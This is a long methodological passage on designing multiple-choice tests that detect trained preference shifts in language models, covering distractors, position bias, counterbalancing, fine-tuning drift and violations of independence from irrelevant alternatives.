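Buchanan and Foster state that each sampled choice between two options adds information about the log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p), which also determines the sensitivity of the share. Questions with extreme probabilities therefore add little information, however different the options are. Claude and GPT models returned only letters, so Buchanan and Foster had to ask them each question 20 to 50 times to test whether the choices were consistent. Gemini also returned the probabilities of the first token, so one query per question was enough for the same tests. Even 20 replies can easily be uninformative, because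 they are all identical 36 per cent of the time when the true share is 95 per cent.

In this situation, distractors can lower the leading option's share, which a change of scale can't do. In the example with a share of 99.8 per cent, three more rivals as strong as the first would lower it to 99.2 per cent and reduce the chance of a hundred identical replies from 82 to 45 per cent. This gain is real but modest. Bringing the share down to 50 per cent would take rivals with a combined strength about 500 times that of the first.

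Raising the temperature also spreads the replies out, but it shrinks the effect the researcher is looking for. At a temperature of 2, the share of 99.8 per cent falls to 95.7 per cent, and a shift of 1 nat becomes half a nat. The information per reply, which is p(1 − p) divided by the square of the temperature, rises about fivefold in this case. At L = 3 with one rival, the same change would reduce the information slightly. A higher temperature also moves probability to tokens outside the list, so more replies may be unusable.

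Greedy decoding is the worst case, because on a question with two options, changes in the cat's share of the probability above 50 per cent do not affect the reply. Win rates calculated from probabilities avoid this problem, but they have their own ceiling, which no rival option can raise.

### Diagnosing a ceiling before the main experiment

Whether a list has a ceiling depends on the model as well as the options. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility score to each model's portfolio choices. One unit of utility equals one percentage point of expected return at a fixed level of risk. For two portfolios that differ by three units, their estimates imply that Gemma 4 31B would choose the better one 98.8 per cent of the time, which is close to the ceiling. They imply that Llama 3.1 8B would choose it 52.9 per cent of the time, which is near the point where the question is most sensitive.

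The researcher should therefore test the proposed list on the untrained model and a control model before training any model towards the target. The untrained model's answers show any default favourites, but the decision about the list should rest mainly on the control, because the preference shift is measured from how often the control picks the target.

The next step is to look at the target's share on each question, because an average can hide both a ceiling and a floor. Suppose the cat's share averages 60 per cent over 50 questions. If its share is 60 per cent on every question, a shift of 1 nat raises the average by 20.3 points. If its share is 99 per cent on 30 questions and 1.5 per cent on the other 20, the same shift raises the average by only 1.4 points.

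The order of the options could easily produce a split like that. When Buchanan and Foster offered Qwen 3 14B two identical portfolios, it put about 99.9 per cent of its probability on one of the letters. Six of the seven open models favoured the first option to some degree. If a model prefers the cat to the lion by 1 nat and first place adds 6 nats, the cat gets 99.9 per cent when it comes first and 0.7 per cent when it comes second. The average, 50.3 per cent, looks like indifference, but without the position bias the cat would get 73.1 per cent. Buchanan and Foster correct for position by averaging the log-odds across orders. In this example the log-odds are 7 and −5, which average to 1, the true preference. A pilot should therefore present the options in more than one order and keep the results for each order separate.

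What to do next depends on the pattern and on what the researcher can read from the model:

- **If the probabilities are available,** shares near 0 or 100 per cent call for log-odds. The list can stay as it is, unless the researcher wants distractors for some other reason.
- **If only letters are available and the target's share is high in every order,** the list needs more rival strength. The control's odds give the factor by which to increase it. At 90 per cent, for example, the rivals should be about nine times as strong in total. If the list is already long, replacing a distractor that the model never picks with a popular one will do more than adding another unpopular one.
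- **If only letters are available and the share is low in every order,** the researcher should remove a strong rival or replace it with a weaker one. Adding distractors would make the floor worse.
- **If the share is high in some orders and low in others,** position is the likely cause. More rivals would lower the high shares and the low ones together, so the remedy is to reduce the position bias, for instance with different labels or wording, and repeat the pilot.

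If the researcher expects a rise of a known size, the best starting share is below 50 per cent. A shift of 1 nat, for example, produces the largest change, 24.5 points, when it takes the target from 37.8 to 62.2 per cent. In a study with swapped training, the researcher expects movement in both directions, so the starting share should be 50 per cent.

Buchanan and Foster recommend a similar two-stage design for sampled choices. The first round is broad, and the second concentrates on questions near indifference and repeats them more often. They did not use this design in their main experiment because they wanted to give every model the same questions. If each model gets rival options suited to its own preferences, the resulting shares are no longer directly comparable between models. A study that compares a trained model with its own control avoids this problem as long as both get the same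 final list.

The researcher should settle that list before seeing any trained model's answers, since they could otherwise pick the rivals that make the effect look largest. If the letters are sampled, the researcher should also collect fresh replies from the control for the main comparison. Some questions will have come out near 50 per cent in the pilot by luck, and reusing those replies would carry that luck into the control's score.

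## Telling a preference shift from a spurious signal

When the target's share rises after training, the researcher still has to rule out causes other than a preference for it. One way is to compare the results with the pattern Luce's rule predicts. If training changes only the value of the cat, the odds between the other animals stay the same, so every rival loses the same proportion of its share. In the invented example of the control and trained models, cat rose from 40 to 70 per cent and each of the four rivals fell by half.

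A test with only two options can't show how a shift affects different rivals, because whatever one option gains, the other loses. With more options, some false signals can be detected because they affect the rivals unequally, but others produce the same pattern as a real preference.

| Cause of the false signal | Cat and lion only | Cat, lion and three other animals |
|---|---|---|
| The answers become more even | An unpopular cat gains | Other unpopular animals gain as well |
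| Some answers ignore the content | The cat collects half of them | Every animal collects a fifth of them |
| The model comes to favour the cat's place or letter | The cat gains | The cat gains and all rivals lose the same proportion |
| Training moves many animals at once | The cat may gain | Several animals move together |
| Training favours the cat for an unrelated reason | The cat gains | The cat gains and all rivals lose the same proportion |

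The pattern is only a guide, because models depart from Luce's rule and a real preference for cats might extend to lions. A small departure from equal losses is therefore weak evidence of a spurious signal.

### A flatter distribution

Training can make a model less decided in general, so its answers spread more evenly over the options. Suppose the control model strongly favours the lion, and training meant to make it prefer the cat moves each option's share halfway to 20 per cent, an even share among five options, without creating any liking for cats.

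| Animal | Control | Trained | Change in points | Change in cat's log-odds against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (target) | 10% | 15% | +5 | – |
| Lion | 50% | 35% | −15 | +0.76 |
| Panda | 30% | 25% | −5 | +0.59 |
| Penguin (distractor) | 6% | 13% | +7 | −0.37 |
| Phoenix (distractor) | 4% | 12% | +8 | −0.69 |

A comparison of only the cat and the lion would look like a success, since the cat's share of the two rises from 17 to 30 per cent. Comparing only the three targets would be just as misleading. Rescaled to those three, the cat's share rises from 11 to 20 per cent, the lion's falls from 56 to 47 and the panda's stays at 33, which looks like a shift in preference from lions to cats. The cause is visible only when the distractors are included, because both of them gained more than the cat did.

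Log-odds don't solve this problem. The cat's log-odds against all the other options combined rise by 0.46 nats, which a researcher could easily report as a preference shift.

If λ is the fraction of the way that each share moves towards uniform, the new share is

p′ = p + λ(1/k − p).

Here k is 5, and λ can be estimated from how far the rivals moved towards 20 per cent. The lion moved 15 of the 30 points that separated it from 20 per cent, the penguin 7 of 14 and the phoenix 8 of 16, so λ is 0.5. The cat started 10 points below 20 per cent, so it should have gained 5 points, which is exactly what it gained. No preference shift is needed to explain the gain. If the cat had reached 25 per cent, the excess over the predicted 15 per cent would have needed another explanation.

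Flattening lowers the share of a target that starts above 1/k, so a study of lions would have reported a 15-point fall. If training instead concentrates the answers on a few favourites, a popular target looks more popular. This is harder to spot because most of the rivals lose share, as they would after a real shift. Read from right to left, the table shows the lion gaining 15 points while the penguin and the phoenix both fall. But the phoenix keeps a third of its share, the penguin keeps nearly half and the panda gains, which a change in the lion's value alone wouldn't produce.

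### Answers that ignore the content

A model may answer some questions without regard to what the options say, perhaps because the wording confuses it. If a fraction r of its answers is of this kind and the researcher balances the order of the options, these answers fall equally on all k of them. The observed share of the target is then

(1 − r)p + r/k,

where p is its share among the other answers. With r at 20 per cent, the term r/k adds 10 points to the target on a list of two, 4 points on a list of five and 2 points on a list of ten. Distractors shrink this error but never remove it.

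The formula is the same as the one for flattening, with r in place of λ. The trained model in the table could therefore be ignoring the content half the time. Of the cat's 15 per cent, 10 points would come from answers that ignore the content and 5 from the cat's original popularity.

If r is the same in the control and the trained model, the added term cancels from the preference shift, but the measured shift is the real shift multiplied by 1 − r. If r is 0.2, a real shift of 20 points is measured as 16. If training changes r, the measured shift includes part of that change.

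Unpopular distractors help to detect this, because no option's share can fall below r/k. The trained model chose the phoenix 12 per cent of the time, so its r is at most 5 × 12 = 60 per cent. The control chose it 4 per cent of the time, so its r is at most 20 per cent. The limit is tightest when the distractor is an animal that the model would almost never choose on its merits.

This reasoning depends on balancing the order of the options. If the order is fixed, answers that don't depend on content all go to the position the model is biased toward, so the target option receives either all of them or none, depending on its position.

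### Position bias and label bias

A model with a position bias picks an option because of its position in the list, and one with a label bias picks it because of its letter. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, suggest that a model may favour A because that token is common in English, or the last option because it is the most recent text. They moved the correct answers to teachers' exam questions through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. But D was always the fourth option, so either its letter or its position could have caused this.

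Either bias can imitate a preference. Suppose the cat is always option B and training raises the logit of B by 0.5 nats. On a list of two equally popular animals, the cat's share rises from 50 to 62.2 per cent. On a list of five, it rises from 20 to 29.2 per cent and each rival's share falls from 20 to 17.7. The error in percentage points is smaller on the longer list, but the rivals all lose the same amount, so the result is indistinguishable from a real preference shift of 0.5 nats.

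In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these biases in recent models. They gave the models a four-option knowledge test with every right answer placed first, then second, third and fourth. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. In the "reasoned" columns, the prompt told the model to think step by step before answering.

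| Model | English, direct | English, reasoned | Chinese, reasoned | Arabic, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased and that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune. The conclusion about size holds less well for direct answers, where Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B. Direct answers matter most here because a researcher who reads the letters' probabilities in a single forward pass gives the model no chance to reason. Adding five solved examples to the prompt widened the gap for direct answers from 15.3 to 56.9 points in Qwen3-1.7B and from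 1.6 to 10.1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

These figures probably understate the problem for preference tests. A model that can identify the right answer will usually give it despite a mild bias toward another letter, but when a question has no right answer, the same bias can determine the model's choice. In an extreme case, Buchanan and Foster showed Qwen 3 14B two identical portfolios, and the model put almost all the probability on one letter.

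It is less clear whether the bias comes mainly from the options' positions or their letters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zheng and co-workers on older models, in which letters mattered more: removing them cut the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's performance across options from 5.5 to 1.0. In *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025), shuffling the order evened out Claude 3 Haiku's choices more than removing the letters did. Doing both lowered accuracy from 68 to 24 per cent, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to the model losing its shortcuts. But either step alone lowered accuracy by at most three points, and 24 per cent is about what random scoring gives with four options, so a fault in matching replies to the shuffled options would explain the drop equally well.

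A researcher who only wants to remove the letter and position biases doesn't need to separate them. If the letters stay in alphabetical order and the animals rotate through the list, each animal appears with every letter and in every position. Separating the biases requires lists with the letters out of order, such as one that begins with D.

### Changing the order of the options

Without reordering, a tendency to pick one position can inflate a model's score. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models 224 scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action, and scored each model by how often it chose the one that expressed a particular value, such as a secular outlook. In 129 of the 141 items whose options they could classify automatically, the counted answer came second, and they kept that order throughout. If a model ignored the content in 10 per cent of its answers and took the second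 option each time, those answers would add about 9 points to its score on these items, compared with 5 if the order were balanced.

Didenko and colleagues' main finding is that the models rank similarly across roles, topics, languages and temperatures. This does not rule out an order effect, because a model's tendency to pick the second option would raise its score in every condition and so help keep the ranking stable. They acknowledge this possible effect and plan to repeat part of the test in both orders. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but they did not keep a record of its sample size or effect sizes.

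Researchers counterbalance a test by varying the order so that no option benefits from its place. The most thorough method uses every possible order, which means 2 for two options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are options, and puts each option in each place exactly once. For the five animals, it could look like this:

| Order | A | B | C | D | E |
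|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phoenix | cat | penguin | panda | lion |
| 2 | cat | penguin | panda | lion | phoenix |
| 3 | penguin | panda | lion | phoenix | cat |
| 4 | panda | lion | phoenix | cat | penguin |
| 5 | lion | phoenix | cat | penguin | panda |

With 50 wordings of the question, this takes 250 prompts instead of 6,000. The square balances places but not neighbours, and the penguin directly follows the cat in four of the five orders. This may matter, because in a knowledge test with Claude 3 Haiku, Jeong and colleagues found that the wrong answer most similar to the right one received 43.6 per cent of choices when it was next to the right one and 33.4 per cent when it wasn't. (These must be shares of the wrong choices, since the model got 67 per cent of the questions right.) For an even number of options, a different square can also put each option directly after every other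 one exactly once. Five options need a pair of squares, or ten orders, to balance the neighbours.

Random shuffling is the simplest method, but it balances the option positions only on average. Over 50 questions, the cat should appear second ten times, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A model that always answered B would therefore choose the cat 20 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. Giving the control and the trained model the same shuffled lists removes much of this noise from the comparison.

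Jeong and colleagues propose unequal placement instead. They use content-free prompts, which ask the model to choose among random strings of letters, to measure how often it chooses each position. They then place the right answer in each position with a probability inversely proportional to that frequency, so that a model answering by position alone is right at most 1/k of the time, where k is the number of options. This is useful in a knowledge test but unsuitable for a preference test, because it puts the target option at a disadvantage. If five positions attract 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of answers made by position alone, a target placed this way would receive 15.4 per cent of them and the other options an average of 21.2 per cent each. Equal placement gives every option 20 per cent. The content-free prompts are still useful for preference tests, since a difference between the control's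 and the trained model's answers to them would show that training had changed the position bias.

### A ten-option Latin square in practice

Rahman and Salam (2026) used a Latin square to order the answers in *CCD-Bench*. An OpenAI reasoning model wrote ten acceptable answers to each of 2,182 everyday dilemmas, one for each of ten cultural regions, and human reviewers checked them. Rahman and Salam then recorded which answers 17 models chose. Each dilemma's answers apparently appeared in only one order, but across the dilemmas each region's answers appeared almost equally often in each of the ten positions.

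If an answer's position did not matter, each position would account for 10 per cent of a region's selections. For nine of the ten regions, the first position accounted for more than that, up to 15.6 per cent for Confucian Asia. The answers for Nordic Europe, the most popular in every model, were chosen most often in fourth position, which accounted for 12.7 per cent of their selections.

Rahman and Salam call these effects negligible. They measured unevenness with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and found values between 0.051 and 0.088, below the conventional threshold of 0.10. But on a list of ten, values below that threshold can still reflect sizeable differences. By their formula, a V of 0.088 means that each position's share typically deviates by 2.6 percentage points from the expected 10 per cent, or about a quarter. That was the value for Eastern Europe, whose answers the models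 chose about 8.7 per cent of the time when listed first and 3.6 per cent when listed eighth. If the order had been fixed, the least popular region could have seemed close to average or far below it, depending on its position. The figures also pool all 17 models, so opposite biases in different models may have partly cancelled out.

The balanced order still protects the overall ranking of regions, because each region appeared in both good and bad positions, but it doesn't protect the result for any single dilemma that appeared in only one order. Researchers who want to interpret individual preference questions need to run the full square on each one.

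Didenko and colleagues list checks for order effects that don't need an answer key. If every option appears equally often in every position, a model unaffected by order should choose each position equally often, whatever it prefers. Researchers can also count how often the model's choice changes when the same options are reordered. These checks are useful because an average over orders can look reasonable even when the model has mostly been choosing by position.

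In that situation, counterbalancing keeps the position bias from favouring either option but can leave the test barely able to detect a change in preference. In the earlier example, the model prefers the cat to the lion by 1 nat and being listed first adds 6 nats. If training raises the preference to 2 nats, the cat's average share over both orders rises only from 50.3 to 50.9 per cent. Without the position bias, it would have risen from 73.1 to 88.1 per cent. Averaging the log-odds over both orders instead recovers the full shift of 1 nat, provided the effect of position simply adds to the preference.

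Repeating an identical prompt gives the same probabilities, apart from small differences in computation, so a researcher who can read them should use any extra queries to try new option orders. New orders may also be more useful than repetition when the researcher has only sampled letters. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 judged pairs of texts. With the same number of queries, agreement with human judgements was slightly higher when the order changed (62.5 per cent) than when the prompt was repeated (60.9 per cent).

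### Drift from fine-tuning

Kim and Choi encountered the order problem in their study of judges with hidden animal preferences. They gave students forced choices between two animals, using 40 templates and both orders, and the result often changed sign when the order was reversed. They therefore did not use this measure for individual pairs of runs. Their main measure was the preference margin, which is the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, averaged over 40 separate test items with no list of options.

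The margin avoids position bias, but it can still drift regardless of the judge's preference. In one set of runs, a small Llama model wrote lists of numbers for a judge prompted to love elephants. Its margin for elephant over tiger rose by an average of 0.79 nats, which more than doubled the odds. In the matching runs, where the judge loved tigers, the same margin rose by 0.88 nats. Nearly all of the increase was common to both sets of runs, and the margin rose slightly more when the judge loved tigers, the opposite of what a transfer of preference would produce. Comparing only the elephant runs with the untrained model would have made this drift look like a strong transfer of the judge's preference.

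The error can also hide a real effect. With sloths and lemurs in the same set-up, the margin for sloth fell by 0.59 nats under the judge that loved sloths, which alone would suggest that the training had backfired. But it fell by 0.77 nats under the judge that loved lemurs. Half the difference between the two changes is 0.09 nats in favour of the sloth, and the effect persisted when Kim and Choi extended the experiment to 16 pairs.

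Pairing runs with opposite judges cancels this shared drift, much as the swapped students do in the five-animal test. A control trained with a neutral judge would also remove the drift, but an opposite judge gives a more precise estimate. Suppose the trait moves the two students by +s and −s, and each run also has independent random variation with standard deviation σ. Half the difference between the opposite runs estimates s with a standard deviation of σ/√2. The difference between a biased and a neutral run estimates s with a standard deviation of √2σ, which is twice as large, so the neutral design would need four times as many runs for the same precision. This advantage depends on the two effects being equal and opposite. Both designs need repeated runs because neither removes the random variation.

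Kim and Choi confirmed the distinction between drift and transfer by rewarding both students, in two set-ups, with the average of the two judges' scores. This removed only the part of the reward on which the judges disagreed. The students moved about as far from their starting point as before, but the transfer disappeared.

Training can also change how readily a model names any animal. On open questions, the average log-probability of the two animal names fell by more than 0.45 nats in 25 of the 46 combinations that Kim and Choi could analyse. They did not use the open-question scores for those 25 combinations. Rescaled letter probabilities avoid this problem.

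Distractors can show whether the remaining drift is broad. If the penguin and the phoenix rise along with the cat, training has probably changed something other than the liking for cats. Distractors can also help show which name in a pair moved. The margin between elephant and tiger can't show this, so Kim and Choi rescored all twelve animal names in their study. The other ten served as distractors, although they were targets elsewhere. In one set of Qwen runs with warblers and slugs, the warbler was the only name of the twelve to move towards the student whose judge loved warblers. In another set, an apparent transfer towards the elephant came from a shift in the tiger's name, while the elephant did not stand out from the other ten.

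### Errors that no distractor can catch

Separating a preference for the target from a bias towards its fixed place or letter requires reordering the options. A control model is only a partial substitute. Comparing the two models in log-odds removes the bias if it is the same in both and adds to the log-odds, but any change that training makes to the bias stays in the result. Longer lists don't help, because the bias lowers the probability of every added animal by the same proportion.

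Detecting drift that happens to favour the target requires a control model that has been through the same training, preferably towards an opposite target. Reordering the options won't detect this drift, because the model does put more probability on the target, say "cat", in every position. A longer list may even make the false result more convincing by showing that "cat" gained on four other animals instead of one.

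The two remedies require very different amounts of compute. With an open model, a Latin square for five options takes five forward passes per wording, so there is little reason to omit it. Each additional control needs its own training run, so most of the budget should go to controls.

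## How an added option changes the odds between the others

Many of the calculations so far rely on IIA, the assumption that adding a phoenix to the list does not change the odds of cat against lion. If IIA fails, the phoenix alters the preference the test is meant to measure, and odds from a list of five animals no longer apply to a list of three. IIA fails for people in several well-known ways. It also fails for language models, sometimes by more than the effects researchers are trying to detect.

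### How the assumption fails for people

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, credit Gerard Debreu with the oldest objection to Luce's rule. He pointed out in 1960 that it gives odd results for near-duplicates. Transport researchers know this as the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and a blue bus then starts running on the same route. Luce's rule gives each option a third, so the commuter drives less often even though the new bus differs only in colour. It seems more likely that the commuter still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the car against the red bus then double, a shift of 0.69 nats.

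Amos Tversky generalised the point in 1972. He described a similarity effect, in which a new option takes its share mainly from the options most like it. Adding a tiger to a list of cat and lion should therefore reduce the lion's share more than the cat's. In his theory, elimination by aspects, a chooser picks one feature at a time and drops every option that lacks it until only one is left. The two buses share every feature that separates them from the car, so adding a second bus does not make the chooser less likely to drive.

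Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding a decoy can draw people towards one of the existing options, the target. The decoy is worse than the target in every respect, but not worse than the other option in every respect, and people rarely choose it. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapts their design to language models. *Maximin Safety* (2015) gives an example in which 36 per cent of 106 people preferred a Cross pen to six dollars in cash. When the choice also included an option inferior to the pen, 46 per cent took the pen. At most 54 per cent can then have taken the cash, so the log-odds of pen against cash rose by at least 0.42 nats. Luce's rule can't produce the rise in the pen's share, because under the rule a new option lowers the share of every existing one.

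In 1989, Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when a new one makes it look like the middle choice. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that models choosing between job candidates also showed this effect, and were more likely to choose a candidate who had the most balanced qualifications of the three. A decoy also raised a candidate's chances if it was worse than that candidate but not the other. A decoy worse than both made little difference, as in experiments with people.

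Decoy and compromise effects need options with attributes that the chooser can compare, such as price or years of experience. Lists of names often lack such attributes. For example, it is hard to say what would make a penguin worse than a cat in every respect. Similarity between the options is the more obvious concern for these lists.

### Adding one option to a pair

Rajput and colleagues tested IIA on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Before taking any measurements, they registered five hypotheses and fixed the questions, the added options and the analysis code. They then made 299,463 calls to the model, which cost $6.79 in total.

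These were classification tasks with right answers, unlike preference questions. Jev had to identify the purpose of a bank customer's message (the BANKING77 dataset), the purpose of a more general request (CLINC150) or the topic of a news article (AG News). For each question, the researchers took the right answer and Jev's most probable wrong answer. They measured the log-odds between the two with only those options listed, then again with a third option added, averaging over both orders of the original pair. The main analysis covers questions on which both answers had a probability of at least 5 per cent in an earlier run with the full list of labels.

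Jev gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same call twice, so the log-odds would change a little even if the added option had no effect. The researchers therefore ran every list twice. If ΔL is the observed change in log-odds, and n₂ and n₃ are the differences between the two runs of the two-option and three-option lists, they calculated

y = ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2.

Each of the differences n₂ and n₃ contains the noise of two runs, so half the sum of their squares estimates how much noise contributes to ΔL². The average of y over many questions therefore estimates the average squared shift without the noise. Its square root, given in the "typical shift" columns below, is the typical size of the shift in nats, regardless of direction. In the last two columns, which pool BANKING77 and CLINC150, a positive number means the odds moved towards the right answer on average.

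| Added option | Its share, BANKING77 | Typical shift, BANKING77 | Typical shift, CLINC150 | Average direction, added last | Average direction, added first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label from another subject | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| A random label from the same set | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| The label most like the right answer | 1.0% | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
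| The label most like the wrong answer | 1.3% | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| A paraphrase of the wrong answer | 10.4% | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

All five kinds of added option moved the odds between the other two by more than the noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. An option can affect the result even if a model almost never picks it. For example, a news topic added to a question about banking received about one-thousandth of the probability but typically shifted the odds between the other two options by 0.20 nats.

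Jev reports its probabilities in steps of 0.01, so rounding may have contributed to the smallest shifts, but it can't explain all of them. Rounding matters less when the wrong answer has a probability of at least 10 per cent, and on those questions the typical shifts for the first four kinds of option were still 0.21 to 0.30 nats.

Unrelated options typically shifted the log odds between the other options by 0.20 nats or more, but the shifts went in different directions on different questions and averaged close to zero. A researcher therefore can't correct for a distractor by subtracting a constant. Similar options had a more consistent effect. The label most like the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, as Tversky's similarity effect predicts. The label most like the right answer should likewise have taken probability mainly from the right answer, but it had no clear average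 effect when it came last.

These shifts affect probabilities more than choices. A shift of 0.3 nats moves a probability of 70 per cent down to 63 per cent or up to 76 per cent. Across all the BANKING77 questions, adding one option that was not a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice 5 to 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when the researchers repeated the same call.

### What a near-duplicate does

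The paraphrase tests Luce's rule against elimination by aspects. The table compares their predictions with Jev's average probabilities on BANKING77 and CLINC150.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Predicted by Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
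| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The right answer kept nearly all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wording, while the theory predicts half.

Rajput and colleagues made the same comparison in log-odds. When a rewording of the wrong answer is added, Luce's rule predicts that the log-odds of the right answer stay the same against the original wording and fall by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, against both wordings together. Elimination by aspects predicts that they rise by 0.69 nats against the original and stay the same against both together. The observed changes were +0.37 against the original and −0.11 against both, so neither theory fits.

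The prediction of −0.69 assumes that the paraphrase is as attractive as the original. If it were about half as attractive, as the observed shares suggest, Luce's rule would predict a fall of about 0.42. The rise of 0.37 is therefore stronger evidence against the rule, which predicts no change there however attractive the paraphrase is.

Shares are also a better guide than odds when the added option nearly duplicates an existing one, contrary to the usual advice for when the list changes. Adding the paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the right answer's share by less than two percentage points but raised its odds against the original wrong answer by almost half. Similarly, if adding a tiger to a test of animal preferences drew choices mostly from the lion, the log-odds of cat against lion would rise even though the model was no more likely to pick the cat.

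### From three options to 255

Rajput and colleagues also kept the original pair in the first two places and added other labels after it. The table gives the typical shift in the pair's log-odds, in nats, compared with a list of only those two.

| Options on the list | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated labels added | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
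| Labels from the same set added first | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The shift in the odds grew with each doubling of the list and showed no sign of levelling off. At 255 options it was about 1 nat, enough to lower a probability of 70 per cent to 46 per cent or raise it to 86 per cent. Unrelated labels reduced the odds of the right answer more than related ones did. At 255 options they lowered its log-odds by 0.31 nats on average, although together they received only 6.8 per cent of the probability.

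In another model, longer lists moved the odds towards the right answer. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested Laya, a small open model that does the same job as Jev. Each of their lists contained all the shorter ones, and they compared the scores of the right answer and one fixed wrong answer. The gap between the two scores widened by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the list doubled in length, depending on the task and the version of Laya. The direction of the effect is therefore hard to predict from list length alone.

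These figures are for Laya's raw scores, which the software divides by a temperature before calculating probabilities. The version with the 2.07-nat increase uses a temperature of 5, so the log-odds users see rise by only 0.41 nats per doubling. The released version uses a temperature that depends on the number of options, 1.91 for two and 1.00 for six to ten. On one task, its raw gap grew from 5.3 nats with two options to 6.0 with ten, while the log-odds users see grew from 2.8 to 6.0. Most of that increase in log-odds came from the change in temperature, which a researcher comparing published probabilities could easily overlook.

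When a model scores each option separately, the odds between two options barely depend on what else is on the list. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about each option, added options shifted the ratio between two options' scores by no more than 0.02 nats, even with 128 options. However, the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the option Jev chose from a list. Separate questions about cats and lions would probably give more stable scores, but these scores might not predict which animal the model picks when it sees both.

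The interference came from the other options for the same question. Adding as many as 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed the average probability of the right answer by less than 0.0006.

### The method closest to a preference test

Jev is a specialised product, whereas most preference tests use a general language model that reads the whole list of options in its prompt. Rajput and colleagues also tested a model of this kind, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B-Base. They listed all the options in the prompt and read the probability the model assigned to each option's name. Adding one option typically moved the log-odds between the others by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, about two to three times as much as in Jev. The shift was only 0.01 to 0.03 nats in Kev-4B, a model that scores each option without seeing the others.

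This is the study's most worrying result for designers of preference tests. A shift of 0.70 nats doubles the odds, and a shift of 1.10 nats triples them. By comparison, the whole effect of training was 1.25 nats in the invented example of a model trained to prefer cats, and Kim and Choi measured a transfer of only 0.09 nats between sloths and lemurs.

Adding the paraphrase changed Qwen's log-odds between the original pair by an average of −0.01, close to the zero change that Luce's rule predicts. Judged by this average over hundreds of questions, IIA would have appeared to hold, even though the log-odds on individual questions moved by around a nat in both directions. Most preference tests use one list with many rewordings, so these movements may not cancel out. If adding the phoenix favours the cat over the lion, it may do so in most of the rewordings.

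The figure may not apply directly to preference tests. Qwen3.5-4B-Base was not trained to follow instructions, and the researchers read the probabilities of option names instead of letters. The model also did the task badly. On two-option questions that Jev had found difficult, it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one only 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that can barely tell the two answers apart may be unusually sensitive to an added option. But preference questions also lack a right answer that could make the model's choices more stable, so we can't assume that the effect is much smaller there.

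### Portfolios with a useless third option

Buchanan and Foster's study of investment choices provides more direct evidence, because the questions concern preferences. To test IIA, they added to a pair of portfolios a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. Nobody who likes returns and dislikes risk would want it, and a decoy of this kind has little effect on people. Buchanan and Foster scored each model with an index,

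I = 2 / (1 + exp|D|),

where D is the change in the log-odds of the first two portfolios. An index of 1 means that the odds did not change, and it falls towards 0 as the change grows. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers describe IIA as the weakest of the six properties they tested.

The index is easier to interpret when converted back to nats. The third column gives the change in log-odds that would produce each score if the change were the same for every pair of portfolios. Because of the shape of the formula, the true average change is at least this large. The fourth column shows how far a model's log-odds move when one portfolio improves by one unit of utility, equivalent to one percentage point of expected return. The last column divides the third by the fourth.

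| Open model | IIA index | Equivalent change (nats) | Nats per unit of utility | Equivalent change (units of utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
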